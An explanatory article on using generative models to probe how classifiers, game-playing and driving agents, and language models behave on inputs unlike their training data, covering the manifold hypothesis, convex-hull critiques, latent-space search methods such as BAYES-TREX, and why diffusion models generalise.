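# Do samples from generative models reveal how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data?

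## What counts as a region a model has not seen?

A generative model is a machine learning system that produces new examples resembling the data it learned from, such as photographs, street scenes, game positions or written conversations. Researchers also use these models to test other models. They generate inputs with one model, the *generator*, and feed them to the model they want to understand, the *probed model*, whose responses they treat as evidence of what it has learned. The probed model may be a classifier, which assigns a label to each input; an agent, which chooses actions in a game or on a road; or a language model, which answers in text.

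Developers usually examine a model by dividing a labelled collection of data into a training set and a test set, training the model on the first and counting its correct answers on the second. Both sets come from the same collection, so they share its gaps. A situation that turns up once in a million inputs has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000. Collecting a larger and more representative set with correct labels is often impossible or very expensive, according to Riccio and Tonella (2022) in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

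Self-driving cars show how severe the shortage can be. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, report that common classes in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while standard rebalancing techniques usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one. They estimate that evaluating a car's safety requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The problem grows as cars improve, because a safer car yields fewer dangerous events to learn from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a similar mismatch for language models, whose evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions every day.

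A generator can supply examples that existing data lacks. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, observed that methods which explain a classifier through examples mostly pick them from existing data, so they must use a less informative example when the best one is missing. They proposed generating the missing example instead. On a much larger scale, Waymo (2026), in *The Waymo World Model*, described a generator that produces camera and lidar (laser ranging) data for its driving software, including encounters with a tornado and an elephant. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles by then, but it still wanted data on situations its fleet had never directly observed.

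### Distribution, support and manifold

The *data distribution* gives the probability of each possible input in the real world. Its *support* is the set of inputs that can occur. A *low-density region* is a part of the support where real inputs seldom fall. For a camera on a car, a clear afternoon on a city street has high density, a palm-lined street under snow has low density, and a frame of randomly coloured dots lies outside the support.

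Nobody can observe the distribution itself. Developers only have a finite sample of it, which is often unrepresentative. For example, a fleet of vehicles that drives in a few warm cities collects little data on snow. If a kind of input is missing from the training data, it may be impossible or just rare, and developers cannot tell which from the data alone.

The *data manifold* is a geometric description of where realistic inputs lie. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or one point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space are noise. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that setting every pixel at random would practically never produce a natural image, but that slightly deforming a natural image can produce another. Under the manifold hypothesis, which combines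 these two observations, realistic inputs fill a thin, smooth part of the space with far fewer dimensions than the space itself. In this idealised picture, the support lies on the manifold and the density varies along it.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives an expected range of 8 to 11 intrinsic dimensions for the handwritten 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Four of the eight estimators tested gave values in that range, and the others gave values between 7.9 and 84.7. The exact number is uncertain, but every estimate is far below the 784 dimensions of the pixel space. Machine learning researchers seldom use "manifold" in the strict mathematical sense, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns. The data may not form one connected surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*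 (2026) describes evidence that images of different classes lie on separate pieces, which would leave gaps where no real image lies, for example between the 3s and the 8s.

### Three senses of "unseen"

With these terms it is possible to separate three things that people mean when they call an input unseen.

- **A new instance of a familiar kind.** The input matches no training example exactly, but it lies in a region that the training data cover well. Almost every item in an ordinary test set is unseen in this sense.
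- **A rare but possible input.** The input lies in a low-density region. The real world does produce such cases, but the training data hold few of them or none.
- **An input outside the support.** The real distribution for the task cannot produce it. Random dots are one example. A perfectly good photograph of a car is another if the task is to name animals, and Riccio and Tonella point out that an animal classifier will still answer with the name of an animal.

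The differences matter for theory as well as testing. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that some methods for adapting a model to new conditions assume that the test support lies inside the training support. That assumption allows rare inputs but excludes any outside the training support.

An input can easily be new in one sense and familiar in another. In materials science, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests on supposedly unfamiliar inputs. In one type of test, they trained a model without any materials containing a chosen element, then used it to predict the formation energy of those materials. They also checked where the materials fell in the model's internal representation. With magnesium left out, 76% of the magnesium materials still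 lay in regions that the training data covered well. With oxygen left out, 87% of the oxygen materials lay outside such regions, and the model's predictions explained almost none of the variation in their energy. For the rest of the oxygen materials, the predictions explained over 90% of the variation.

Neither element appeared in the training data, so absence alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Other researchers had treated success on materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as a sign of emergent ability. Li and colleagues weakened that claim by applying the same check, which placed 92% of those materials inside familiar regions. Their map measures density in a two-dimensional projection, and *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) cautions that such projections can make familiar points look unfamiliar. Still, the large gap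 in accuracy between the two groups suggests that the map captured a real difference.

Conversely, an input can look familiar to a person but be new to the model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it was given. The network worked on other even numbers nearby but returned nonsense for odd ones, although every odd number lies between two even ones.

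### How generators produce samples

Four families of generator account for most of the work in this area.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two networks. An encoder compresses each training example into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder rebuilds the example from that vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. The user makes a new sample by drawing a random latent vector from that distribution and running the decoder alone.

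A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also turns a random latent vector into a sample, but it consists of two networks trained against each other. One produces images, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Only the image-producing network is needed after training.

A *diffusion model* is trained to estimate the noise that developers have added to real examples. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, often guided by a written prompt.

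A *language model* generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, samples one from those probabilities and appends it to the text.

All four procedures involve chance, and none of them looks up a stored example, although a generator can reproduce one. The families differ in how well they keep to the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find that models able to represent a thin, low-dimensional region, including diffusion models, tend to give better samples. Instead of relying on chance, a researcher can also search the latent vectors for samples that score highly on a target function, which measures how strongly an input triggers the behaviour of interest.

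### Seen by which model?

The generator and the probed model each have their own training data, so calling a region "unseen" also requires saying which model has not seen it. In the table below, a model has "seen" a region if its training data cover that region well, and has not seen it if they include few or no examples from it.

| | Seen by the probed model | Unseen by the probed model |
|---|---|---|
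| **Seen by the generator** | An ordinary street in ordinary weather. The sample adds one more test item of a familiar kind. | An elephant on the road, drawn by a generator that learned from wildlife videos. The generator has data to draw on where the probed model has none. |
| **Unseen by the generator** | A night-time street photograph, imitated by a generator that learned only from studio portraits. An odd reaction may come from the generator's mistakes. | A shape halfway between two digits, when both models learned from clean handwriting. No data tie the sample to anything real. |

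When the generative model and the probed model learn from the same data, they have seen the same regions, so an input is familiar either to both or to neither. Riccio and Tonella describe a tool that uses this overlap to filter inputs. It trains a VAE on the classifier's own training data and flags any input that the VAE reconstructs badly, because that input is probably unfamiliar to the classifier too. The same overlap limits a generator. It has no data from regions that the probed model's training data don't cover, so anything it produces there depends on how it generalises. Such samples can still provoke errors because the two models may generalise differently from identical data.

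When a generator's training data are broader than the model's, the generator may have seen things the model has not. Waymo built its generator by adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to driving. Waymo says most simulators in the industry learn only from the developer's own road recordings. Even with broader data, a single sample can be only partly covered by what the generator has seen. In a generated scene with an elephant, for example, the generator can draw on ordinary video for the camera images. Video contains no laser measurements, so if Waymo's fleet never encountered an elephant, the generator must produce the lidar readings by generalising. Waymo shows examples of such scenes but gives no measurement of how closely they match real sensor readings.

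Sometimes the generator is the model under study, as when researchers sample a language model's answers to study that model. The rows and columns then describe the same training data, and the main question changes from whether an input resembles the world to how often the model produces a given output. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, and estimate it either by sampling many answers to the same query or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every query, a test of 100 queries would miss it 99% of the time, and a test of 10,000 would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once.

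The team used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it covers rare cases but gives no guarantee about new kinds of queries. Another language model wrote the queries, so the inputs again came from a separate generator.

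### Why the convex hull is a poor test

One seemingly exact definition counts an input as unseen when it falls outside the convex hull of the training data. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Every point inside it is a weighted average of training examples. Under this definition, a model interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on inputs outside it.

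*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this test counts practically every new input as unseen when inputs have many dimensions. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Real images behave similarly. The team took a trained image classifier, picked some of its 512 internal features at random, and measured the share of ImageNet test images that fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since the inputs outside the hull include ones that models handle well, the team concluded that hull membership is no guide to performance.

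The convex hull definition fails even when realistic inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because the manifold can be curved. The hull can then exclude realistic inputs and include unrealistic ones. Joshi and colleagues use a toy example in which all realistic inputs lie on a parabola. Any new point on the curve falls outside the hull of the training points, however close its neighbours are, because no point on a parabola is an average of other points on it. The midpoint between two training points is inside the hull but off the curve. Similarly, blending two face photographs pixel by pixel gives a point inside the hull, but usually a ghostly picture that is not a valid face.

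In reply, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argued in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that the hull had been drawn in the wrong space. He trained small networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and compressed the 128 values in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, sometimes only four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and nearly all test images then fell inside the training hull. With 16 numbers, about half did. Whether test images fall inside the hull evidently depends on how many dimensions the analyst keeps, which is a problem for both sides. Freeborn thinks both are probably right, each about a different space.

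More usefully, Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example in the 16-number space predicted misclassification better than hull membership did. His networks were likely to label an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training example, and more likely to mislabel one that was inside the hull but far from any example. The networks were small and the datasets simple, but the result agrees with the materials study, where errors were also more common in regions with few training examples. Distance and density depend on the space in which they are measured, a choice the hull seemed to avoid, because a sample that is far from the training data in pixels may be close to it in the features that the probed model uses.

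## How are generated inputs used to probe a model?

Probing a model with generated inputs takes four steps. Researchers first train a generator on the kind of input the probed model receives, or use an existing one. They then express the behaviour they want to study as a target function, such as a classifier's confidence that an image shows a bag. Next, a search program passes latent vectors through the generator to get inputs, scores the probed model's response to each input with the target function, and adjusts the vectors to improve the score. Finally, people look at the best-scoring inputs and try to work out what they have in common.

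The probed model stays fixed during the search. Most searches use its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each number in the input changes. The generator has a gradient too, so the program can combine the two to calculate how small changes to the latent vector would affect the score. Counterfactual explanations, which alter an existing input until the model changes its answer, often use the same method, but the searches described here don't need an existing input to start from.

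### Why not optimise the pixels directly?

A search can adjust the pixels directly, without a generator, a method researchers call *activation maximisation*. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. The score rises quickly, but the image usually stays meaningless to a person.

Nearly all possible images are noise, even at the 84 by 84 pixels of an Atari game frame, but a neural network returns an output for all of them. Training corrects the network's outputs only on real frames, so its outputs on other images are largely arbitrary and can be higher than on any real frame. Thousands of pixel changes, each too small to notice, can also add up to a large change in the output. A search that maximises only the output therefore tends to leave the data manifold and end at a *fooling example*, an image that produces a high output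 without showing anything recognisable.

With image classifiers, penalising rough or noisy images can help the search produce recognisable pictures. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried smoothness penalties on an agent that plays Atari games, along with blurring and random shifts, rotations and crops, but still got images far from any valid game frame. They attribute this to the agent's internal features being too simple to rebuild a frame from. That is plausible, since training rewards the agent only for scoring points, which it can do without representing the whole screen.

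### Training a generator on an agent's own play

In a 2020 ICLR paper, Rupprecht and colleagues searched a generator's latent vectors instead. Most of the models they probed were deep Q-networks, agents that learn a game by trial and error. For each available action, such an agent computes a *Q-value*, an estimate of the future score if it takes that action now. It then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

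To collect data for the generator, the team let the trained agent play and recorded 10,000 frames. On about one move in ten the agent acted at random, which added some variety. The team then trained a modified VAE with a latent vector of 100 numbers. For a frame s, training reduces a loss with three parts:

L(s) = Lₚ(s) + η Lₐ(s) + λ KL(f(s), N(0, I))

- **Lₚ, the reconstruction error**, is the squared difference between the frame and the VAE's copy of it. A plain VAE counts all pixels equally, so it tends to lose small objects. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, and leaving it out adds almost nothing to the error, although nobody can play without it. The team therefore weighted each pixel by its *saliency*, a measure of how strongly it affects the agent's output.
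- **Lₐ, the agent's perception**, is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the original frame and on the copy. It penalises copies that look right but make the agent respond differently.
- **The KL term** is the usual VAE pressure towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. The encoder f turns each frame into a distribution over latent vectors, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far this distribution is from the standard normal N(0, I), in which every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

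The weights η and λ were 0.001 and 0.0001.

The first two parts tie the generator to the probed model, which has a drawback as well as a benefit. Details that the agent ignores contribute little to the loss, so the generator may reproduce them badly or omit them.

The team measured how much the generator lost by having the agent play using only the generator's copy of each frame. If the copies were perfect, the agent's score would not change. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

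| What the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Copies from a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Copies from a VAE with only the saliency-weighted error | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Copies from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning by 14 points to losing by 8 when it played from a plain VAE's copies of the frames, and the full method restored its score completely. In Q*bert, even the full method recovered less than half of the score. The copies must lack or distort something the agent relies on in that game, so its reactions to generated Q*bert frames partly reflect the generator's errors. The test also covers only copies of real frames. A search produces frames that have no original, and the agent may not treat those as it would real ones, even if it scores well on copies.

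### Searching the latent vectors

Once the generator is ready, the search minimises a quantity that Rupprecht and colleagues call the energy. In short form it is E = T + αR, and in full:

E(x) = T(π(g(x, z))) + α R(x)

Here x holds the means and standard deviations of a distribution over latent vectors, z is the random noise used to sample from it, g is the decoder that turns the sample into a frame, and π is the agent's output on that frame. T is the target function, and R is a *regulariser*, weighted by α, that penalises latent vectors unlike those the generator learned to decode. The method minimises the energy, so to find frames in which the agent strongly favours moving left, the team set T to minus the Q-value of "left".

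Other targets combine the Q-values of all actions. One is used to find frames in which even the best action has a low value, so the agent predicts a low return whatever it does. It replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, Σqᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σe^(βqᵢ), so that every action contributes to the gradient. For Q-values of 1, 2 and 5 with β = 1, this gives about 4.8, close to the true maximum of 5. Another target is used to find frames with a wide gap between the values of the best and worst actions. In Kung Fu Master it produced a frame with enemies on both sides of a weakened player, and in Name This Game a frame with the diver near the pipe that refills the air supply. In both frames, a person can easily see why the choice of action matters.

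The regulariser R is the KL divergence between x and the standard normal, which equals ½Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²). The means μᵢ affect R only through the squared length of the mean vector, and length is a weak safeguard in many dimensions.

A latent vector of 100 independent standard normal numbers has a typical length of about √100 = 10, because each squared coordinate averages 1. If the search moves one coordinate to 5 and leaves the other 99 random, the expected squared length becomes 99 + 25 = 124, and the typical length rises only to about 11.1. Roughly one in twenty ordinary random vectors is longer than that, so a check on the vector's length would miss the change. But a given coordinate has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being 5 or more from zero, so a decoder trained on 10,000 frames was almost certainly never trained on such a value.

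The KL penalty has the same weakness. Setting one mean to 5 adds 12.5 to the penalty, and so does setting all 100 means to 0.5. The penalties are equal because the normal distribution treats all directions alike, but a decoder may respond differently to the two changes. If one coordinate controls the position of an enemy, for example, nobody knows what the decoder will produce when that coordinate is 5. A search is especially likely to create such vectors because it moves furthest along the directions that improve the score fastest. Checking each coordinate separately would catch this example, but would miss an equally extreme move spread over many coordinates. Raising α keeps samples closer to familiar ones, but makes them weaker examples of the behaviour.

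### Novel pixels and novel situations

A generator that only reproduced its training frames would show nothing that wasn't already in the recording, so Rupprecht and colleagues measured how much their samples differed from those frames. They generated frames for a driving simulator and found the closest training frame for each, using squared pixel error. They then counted the pixels that differed by more than 25%. In 99% of samples, over 10% of pixels differed by this much from the closest training frame. In 73% of samples, over 20% of pixels did, and in 16%, over 30% did.

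These figures rule out stored copies, but they are weak evidence that the situations were new. Shifting a familiar street slightly sideways changes many pixels, and so does blurring it, which VAEs tend to do. But a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, stepping in front of the car, would change only about 1% of a 128 by 128 pixel frame. The paper also doesn't report how much newly recorded real frames differ from their closest training frames, so it is hard to judge whether 20% is a lot.

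The team concedes that squared error is a poor way to match images, because the background dominates it. For Seaquest, a submarine game, they also looked for the training frame with the most similar target score. That frame showed the submarine in a similar situation but with the enemies in different places, so by this comparison the sample was a new arrangement of familiar things.

### The submarine that ran out of air

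The clearest discovery also came from Seaquest, a game in which the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. When the team searched for frames that gave a chosen action a high Q-value, many of the results showed a low or nearly empty oxygen meter. These frames appeared for every action, even though going up is the only sensible one when oxygen is that low. The team inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play several games, and it died mainly from suffocation and less often from collisions.

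The samples alone are weaker evidence than they seem. The generator learned from frames of the agent's own games, so if the agent often ran low on oxygen, low oxygen would often appear in samples for any target, or for no target at all. Comparing the samples with frames decoded from random latent vectors would have shown whether the search made low oxygen more common, but the paper reports no such comparison.

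Watching the games confirms directly that the agent suffocates, but the samples showed the team what to look for. The team acknowledges that someone could have found the flaw by going through the 10,000 recorded frames, but reviewing a handful of samples is much faster.

### Arguing from samples that never appeared

In the driving simulator, the team trained agents to go fast while avoiding pedestrians. In one search, they looked for inputs that made an agent brake, and some of the results showed an empty road. The team interpreted this as unnecessary braking, a known problem in automated driving. However, each input to this agent consisted of eight time steps with depth, greyscale and object-category images, and the published pictures show only the category image from the first step. The rest of the input may show something on the road. The paper doesn't describe a follow-up test.

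In a second experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent among "reasonable" pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then searched for generated frames in which the agent expected a low future score. The 16 frames in their figure include traffic lights and other cars, but none shows the agent's car about to hit a person. From this absence, the team concluded that the agent did not recognise the danger of hitting pedestrians.

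That conclusion assumes that the generator could have produced an imminent collision. Under the team's method, the generator was trained on frames from the agent's own driving, and with careful pedestrians those frames would have included few or no collisions. If the generator could not produce one, the samples would contain no collisions whether the agent treated pedestrians as a danger or ignored them, so the absence of collisions would not favour either explanation.

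If pedestrians had little effect on the agent's output, the saliency weighting gave their pixels little weight in the generator's training, so the generator may not have learned to produce pedestrians at all. The agent's insensitivity to pedestrians would then have contributed to the missing collisions by affecting how the generator was trained, not because the agent rated collisions as harmless.

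To separate these explanations, the team could have run a control with an agent known to brake for careless pedestrians. They would keep the same generator and search again for low-scoring frames. If this search also found no collisions, their absence would not be evidence about either agent.

As a different follow-up, the team placed the agent in a second environment, where people crossed the road while looking at their phones, and it ran them over. This result, which would hold without any generated frames, shows that the agent hits pedestrians who step out in front of it, but not why. The agent may not treat collisions as bad, or it may expect a bad outcome but fail to brake in time. Feeding it frames from just before a collision and reading its expected score would help distinguish these explanations. The team had also built the two environments to check that the method could find a problem,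 so the test had one likely flaw to confirm and could not show how often missing samples raise a false alarm.

A more direct approach is to put the missing situation into the input. A student project at Carnegie Mellon inserted artificial jaywalkers into the front-camera images of 144 scenes at each speed tested, then checked whether a driving planner called RAP predicted a path that stopped before the pedestrian. At 3 metres per second, it did so in 48.61% of scenes, although stopping was physically possible in all of them. At 7.5 metres per second, it did so in 7.64%. Because every scene contained a pedestrian, the project did not have to draw conclusions from the absence of pedestrians. However, the planner may react differently to inserted pedestrians than to real ones. The test also judged a single predicted path, without letting the planner revise it as the car moved closer.

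### Sampling instead of optimising

An optimiser looks for extreme cases, which may be very unusual even among inputs that show the behaviour. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, wanted typical ones. Their method asks which realistic inputs make a classifier f report a chosen confidence c, such as 50% "corgi" and 50% "bread". By Bayes' rule, the probability of an input x given that confidence is:

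p(x | f(x) = c) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = c | x)

The first factor on the right is how probable x is in the chosen data distribution. The second is 1 if the classifier's confidence matches the target and 0 otherwise. A program would almost never hit an exact match by chance, so the team replaced the second factor with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.05. If the target confidence is 1, an input at 0.9 gets about 14% of the weight of an exact match, and one at 0.8 gets about 0.03%.

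The program then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits inputs in proportion to their weight. For images, it walks through a generator's latent vectors z and decodes each one into an image g(z). The negative logarithm of the weight is ½‖z‖² + ‖f(g(z)) − c‖² / (2 × 0.05²), plus a constant. Like T + αR, this has one term for the behaviour and one for the length of the latent vector. The main difference is that the method using T + αR descends to a low point, while the random walk samples from the whole distribution.

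Booth and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CLEVR (computer-rendered scenes with simple shapes). Among 10,000 MNIST test images, they found only 12 for which the classifier rated two digits about equally likely, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Their sampler found such ambiguous images for 38 pairs. On Fashion-MNIST, the test set covered 12 pairs and the sampler covered 28.

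To find confident mistakes, the team removed one class from the generator. If the generator cannot produce bags, for example, anything the classifier confidently calls a bag should be an error. The images it confidently called bags included chunky shoes. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, notes that the classifier mistook no ankle boots in the test set for bags, so ordinary testing did not reveal this problem. Calling one of the generated images a bag is a mistake only if people agree that it shows a shoe, which is the kind of question human judges answer in validity studies.

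CLEVR avoids that difficulty because a renderer builds every scene from an explicit list of objects. In one scene with only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that the scene contained a sphere. Removing a small red cylinder lowered the classifier's confidence to 0.1%. This is strong evidence about the classifier, since the scene's contents are known and removing one object isolates the cause.

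Another experiment compared two classifiers trained to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. One had also been adapted to handwriting using unlabelled MNIST images, and it was more accurate on MNIST (71% against 61%). The team sampled images that each classifier was nearly certain about and labelled ten per digit by hand. The adapted classifier was right on 72% of its images and the other on 80%, but with only 100 images for each classifier, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The adapted classifier's failure on the digit 1 is clearer. None of the ten images it confidently called a 1 was a 1, while the other classifier got six of ten right.

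### A control for missing samples

The 38 ambiguous digit pairs came from a VAE. When Booth and colleagues switched to a GAN, they rarely found ambiguous images. The GAN was the better generator by a standard measure of distance from real images, scoring 11.83 against the VAE's 72.33. The sampler might have searched the GAN's latent vectors poorly, or sharp, realistic digits might almost never be ambiguous to the classifier.

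Here the team ran a control that the driving experiment lacked. They trained a second classifier to split its confidence equally between each digit and the next, so it would rate any 0 as half 0 and half 1. With the same GAN, the sampler now found ambiguous images for all ten pairs of neighbouring digits. The team concluded that the sampler worked and that the original classifier was rarely undecided about realistic digits.

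The control is good evidence, but it was an easy test for the sampler because nearly every image of a 0 meets the second classifier's target. Ambiguous images for the original classifier might occupy only a thin band between two digits, which a random walk could miss. The 2020 version by Booth and colleagues adds the more direct observation that the classifier gave extreme confidences to the GAN's images and more moderate ones to the VAE's blurry images. Many of the 38 pairs therefore probably show how the classifier reacts to blur that the generator introduced.

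The sampler also found no ambiguous scenes in CLEVR. Blur cannot explain this, because the renderer produces clean images. Since the classifier is only about 60% accurate, the lack of ambiguous scenes probably means that it is overconfident, as the team suggests. However, they stopped after 500 samples in most CLEVR experiments, which may have been too few to find rare cases. They warn that finding no bad samples does not prove that a model has no defects, and that users might come to trust the model too much.

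Random walks also become inefficient when latent vectors are long. The digit and clothing generators used vectors of 5 numbers, compared with 100 for the Atari games.

### Guided data generation

Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, proposed a general form for such searches. The user writes a *guidance function* G(x), which is low when an input x shows the behaviour of interest. The program then draws samples from the distribution

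p*(x) ∝ e^(−G(x)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how selective the sampling is. At a low temperature, nearly all samples have close to the lowest possible G, much as in the Atari search. At a higher temperature, the samples spread out. The program draws samples by taking steps that lower G, adding random noise to each step, and accepting or rejecting it by a rule that keeps the samples in the right proportions. For images, the program can search over latent vectors z by replacing G(x) with G(φ(z)), where the decoder φ turns z into an image.

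The guidance function determines which kind of input the search finds. One function finds inputs on which a model is undecided, another finds inputs whose predicted label would flip if the model's parameters shifted slightly, and a third finds inputs on which two models disagree. In a toy example, Kıral and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate an inner ring of points from an outer one. The search found that the two disagreed in the empty centre, where there was no training data to constrain either one.

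They also compared two models that predict credit risk from 23 facts about an applicant. The models had similar accuracy, 71.8% and 70.5%, but disagreed on 5.5% of the applicants in the test set and 90.1% of the generated applicants. The 90.1% figure measures how well the search worked, not how often the models would disagree about real people. The 5.5% figure is a better guide to that.

Some of the generated applicants may also be impossible. The search kept each feature within its normal range but used no trained generator to keep the combinations realistic. Compared with the test set, more of the generated applicants had gone a long time since opening their latest account, and more had opened many accounts in the past 12 months. Nobody can have opened their latest account two years ago and several accounts in the past 12 months, but nothing in the search ruled out that combination. The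 team lists constraints between features as future work.

Their experiment with photographs handled this problem better by testing the resulting hypothesis on real data. The team used an existing decoder and searched its latent vectors for images that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, would label "goldfish". Most of these images contained patches of orange, often with a dark spot like an eye, which suggested that the classifier relies on colour. The team then altered the colours of 50 real validation photographs per class and counted how many ResNet50 still labelled correctly.

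| Change to the photographs | Goldfish | Snail | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 45 | 48 |
| Converted to greyscale | 34 | 44 | 48 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 48 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 49 |

ResNet50 recognised 14 fewer goldfish when colour was removed, but only one fewer snail and no fewer zebras. Swapping green and blue, which leaves the red channel intact, reduced the number of goldfish it recognised by just two. ResNet50 evidently uses colour to recognise goldfish, although it still recognised 34 of the 50 without it. The idea came from the generated images, but the evidence comes from real photographs with known changes, so it does not depend on how realistic the generated images were.

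## Why do generators produce anything beyond their training examples?

Searching a generator's outputs for new test inputs only works if the generator can produce something other than its training examples. Diffusion models clearly can, even though one that reached the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce its training images. The models people use must therefore have a higher loss than that, in a way that still produces sensible images. Researchers have explained this in several ways, some of which conflict.

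### The score function

Diffusion models train on noisy copies of images. A noisy copy of an image x is z = αx + σε, where ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. In a common version, the noise level t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, with α = 1 − t and σ = t.

The *score function*, s(z, t) = ∇ log pₜ(z), gives the direction in which z's probability density among noisy images at level t increases fastest. To generate an image, the program lowers t from 1 to 0, using the score to choose each step. Learning the score amounts to learning to remove noise, because the score points from z towards a scaled-down average of the clean images that could have produced z.

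The training set is finite, so the density of its noisy copies has an exact score, called the *empirical score*:

s*(z, t) = (α Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ − z) / σ², where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − αxᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − αxⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that z is a noisy copy of training image i. The formula gives the direction from z towards the average of all the training images, weighted by wᵢ.

The weights are usually very uneven. At t = 0.5, suppose the squared distance from z to αxᵢ is 1,024 for one training image and 1,034 for another. The second is only about 0.5% further away, but its weight is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times smaller. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the resulting feedback, in which each step towards a training image raises that image's weight and so strengthens the pull towards it, until the sample lands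 on the image.

A diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly can only produce copies of it, as Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every training label and still do well on new inputs. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites work by Bertrand and colleagues showing that generalisation happens when the network fails to fit the best solution, and that the randomness of the training targets does not drive it.

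### Training covers only thin shells

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines where this failure occurs. The empirical score is defined for every possible noisy image, but training uses only some of them. A vector of d random standard normal numbers has a length close to √d, so nearly all noisy copies of an image x lie about σ√d from the scaled-down image αx, forming a thin shell around it.

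The models in the study work on compressed images of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. At t = 0.5, the shell has a radius of 0.5 × √4,096 = 32, and nearly all the noisy copies lie at a distance of 31 to 33 from the centre. The team found practically no overlap between the shells of different images up to t = 0.8, but they measured this for only one class, red pandas. Where shells do not overlap, one training image has nearly all the weight, and the model learns to point to it.

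To check whether sampling stays in these shells, the team calculated a ratio for each partly denoised image z:

r = ‖z − αxᵢ‖ / (σ√d)

The experiment tested SiT-XL, a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It used the training image whose ratio was closest to 1, where a ratio of about 1 means that z lies in a shell. For noisy training images, the ratio stayed close to 1. During sampling, it rose above 1 within a few steps, so for most of the process the model was handling inputs it had not been directly trained on.

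Song and colleagues propose that the model learns the empirical score inside the shells but departs from it outside them, which they call *selective underfitting*. They compared four model sizes and found that larger models came closer to the empirical score inside the shells and moved further from it outside. The growing gap outside is more informative than the closer fit inside. The closer fit is weak evidence of memorisation, because the error inside the shells is the training loss minus a constant, and larger models usually reach a lower loss.

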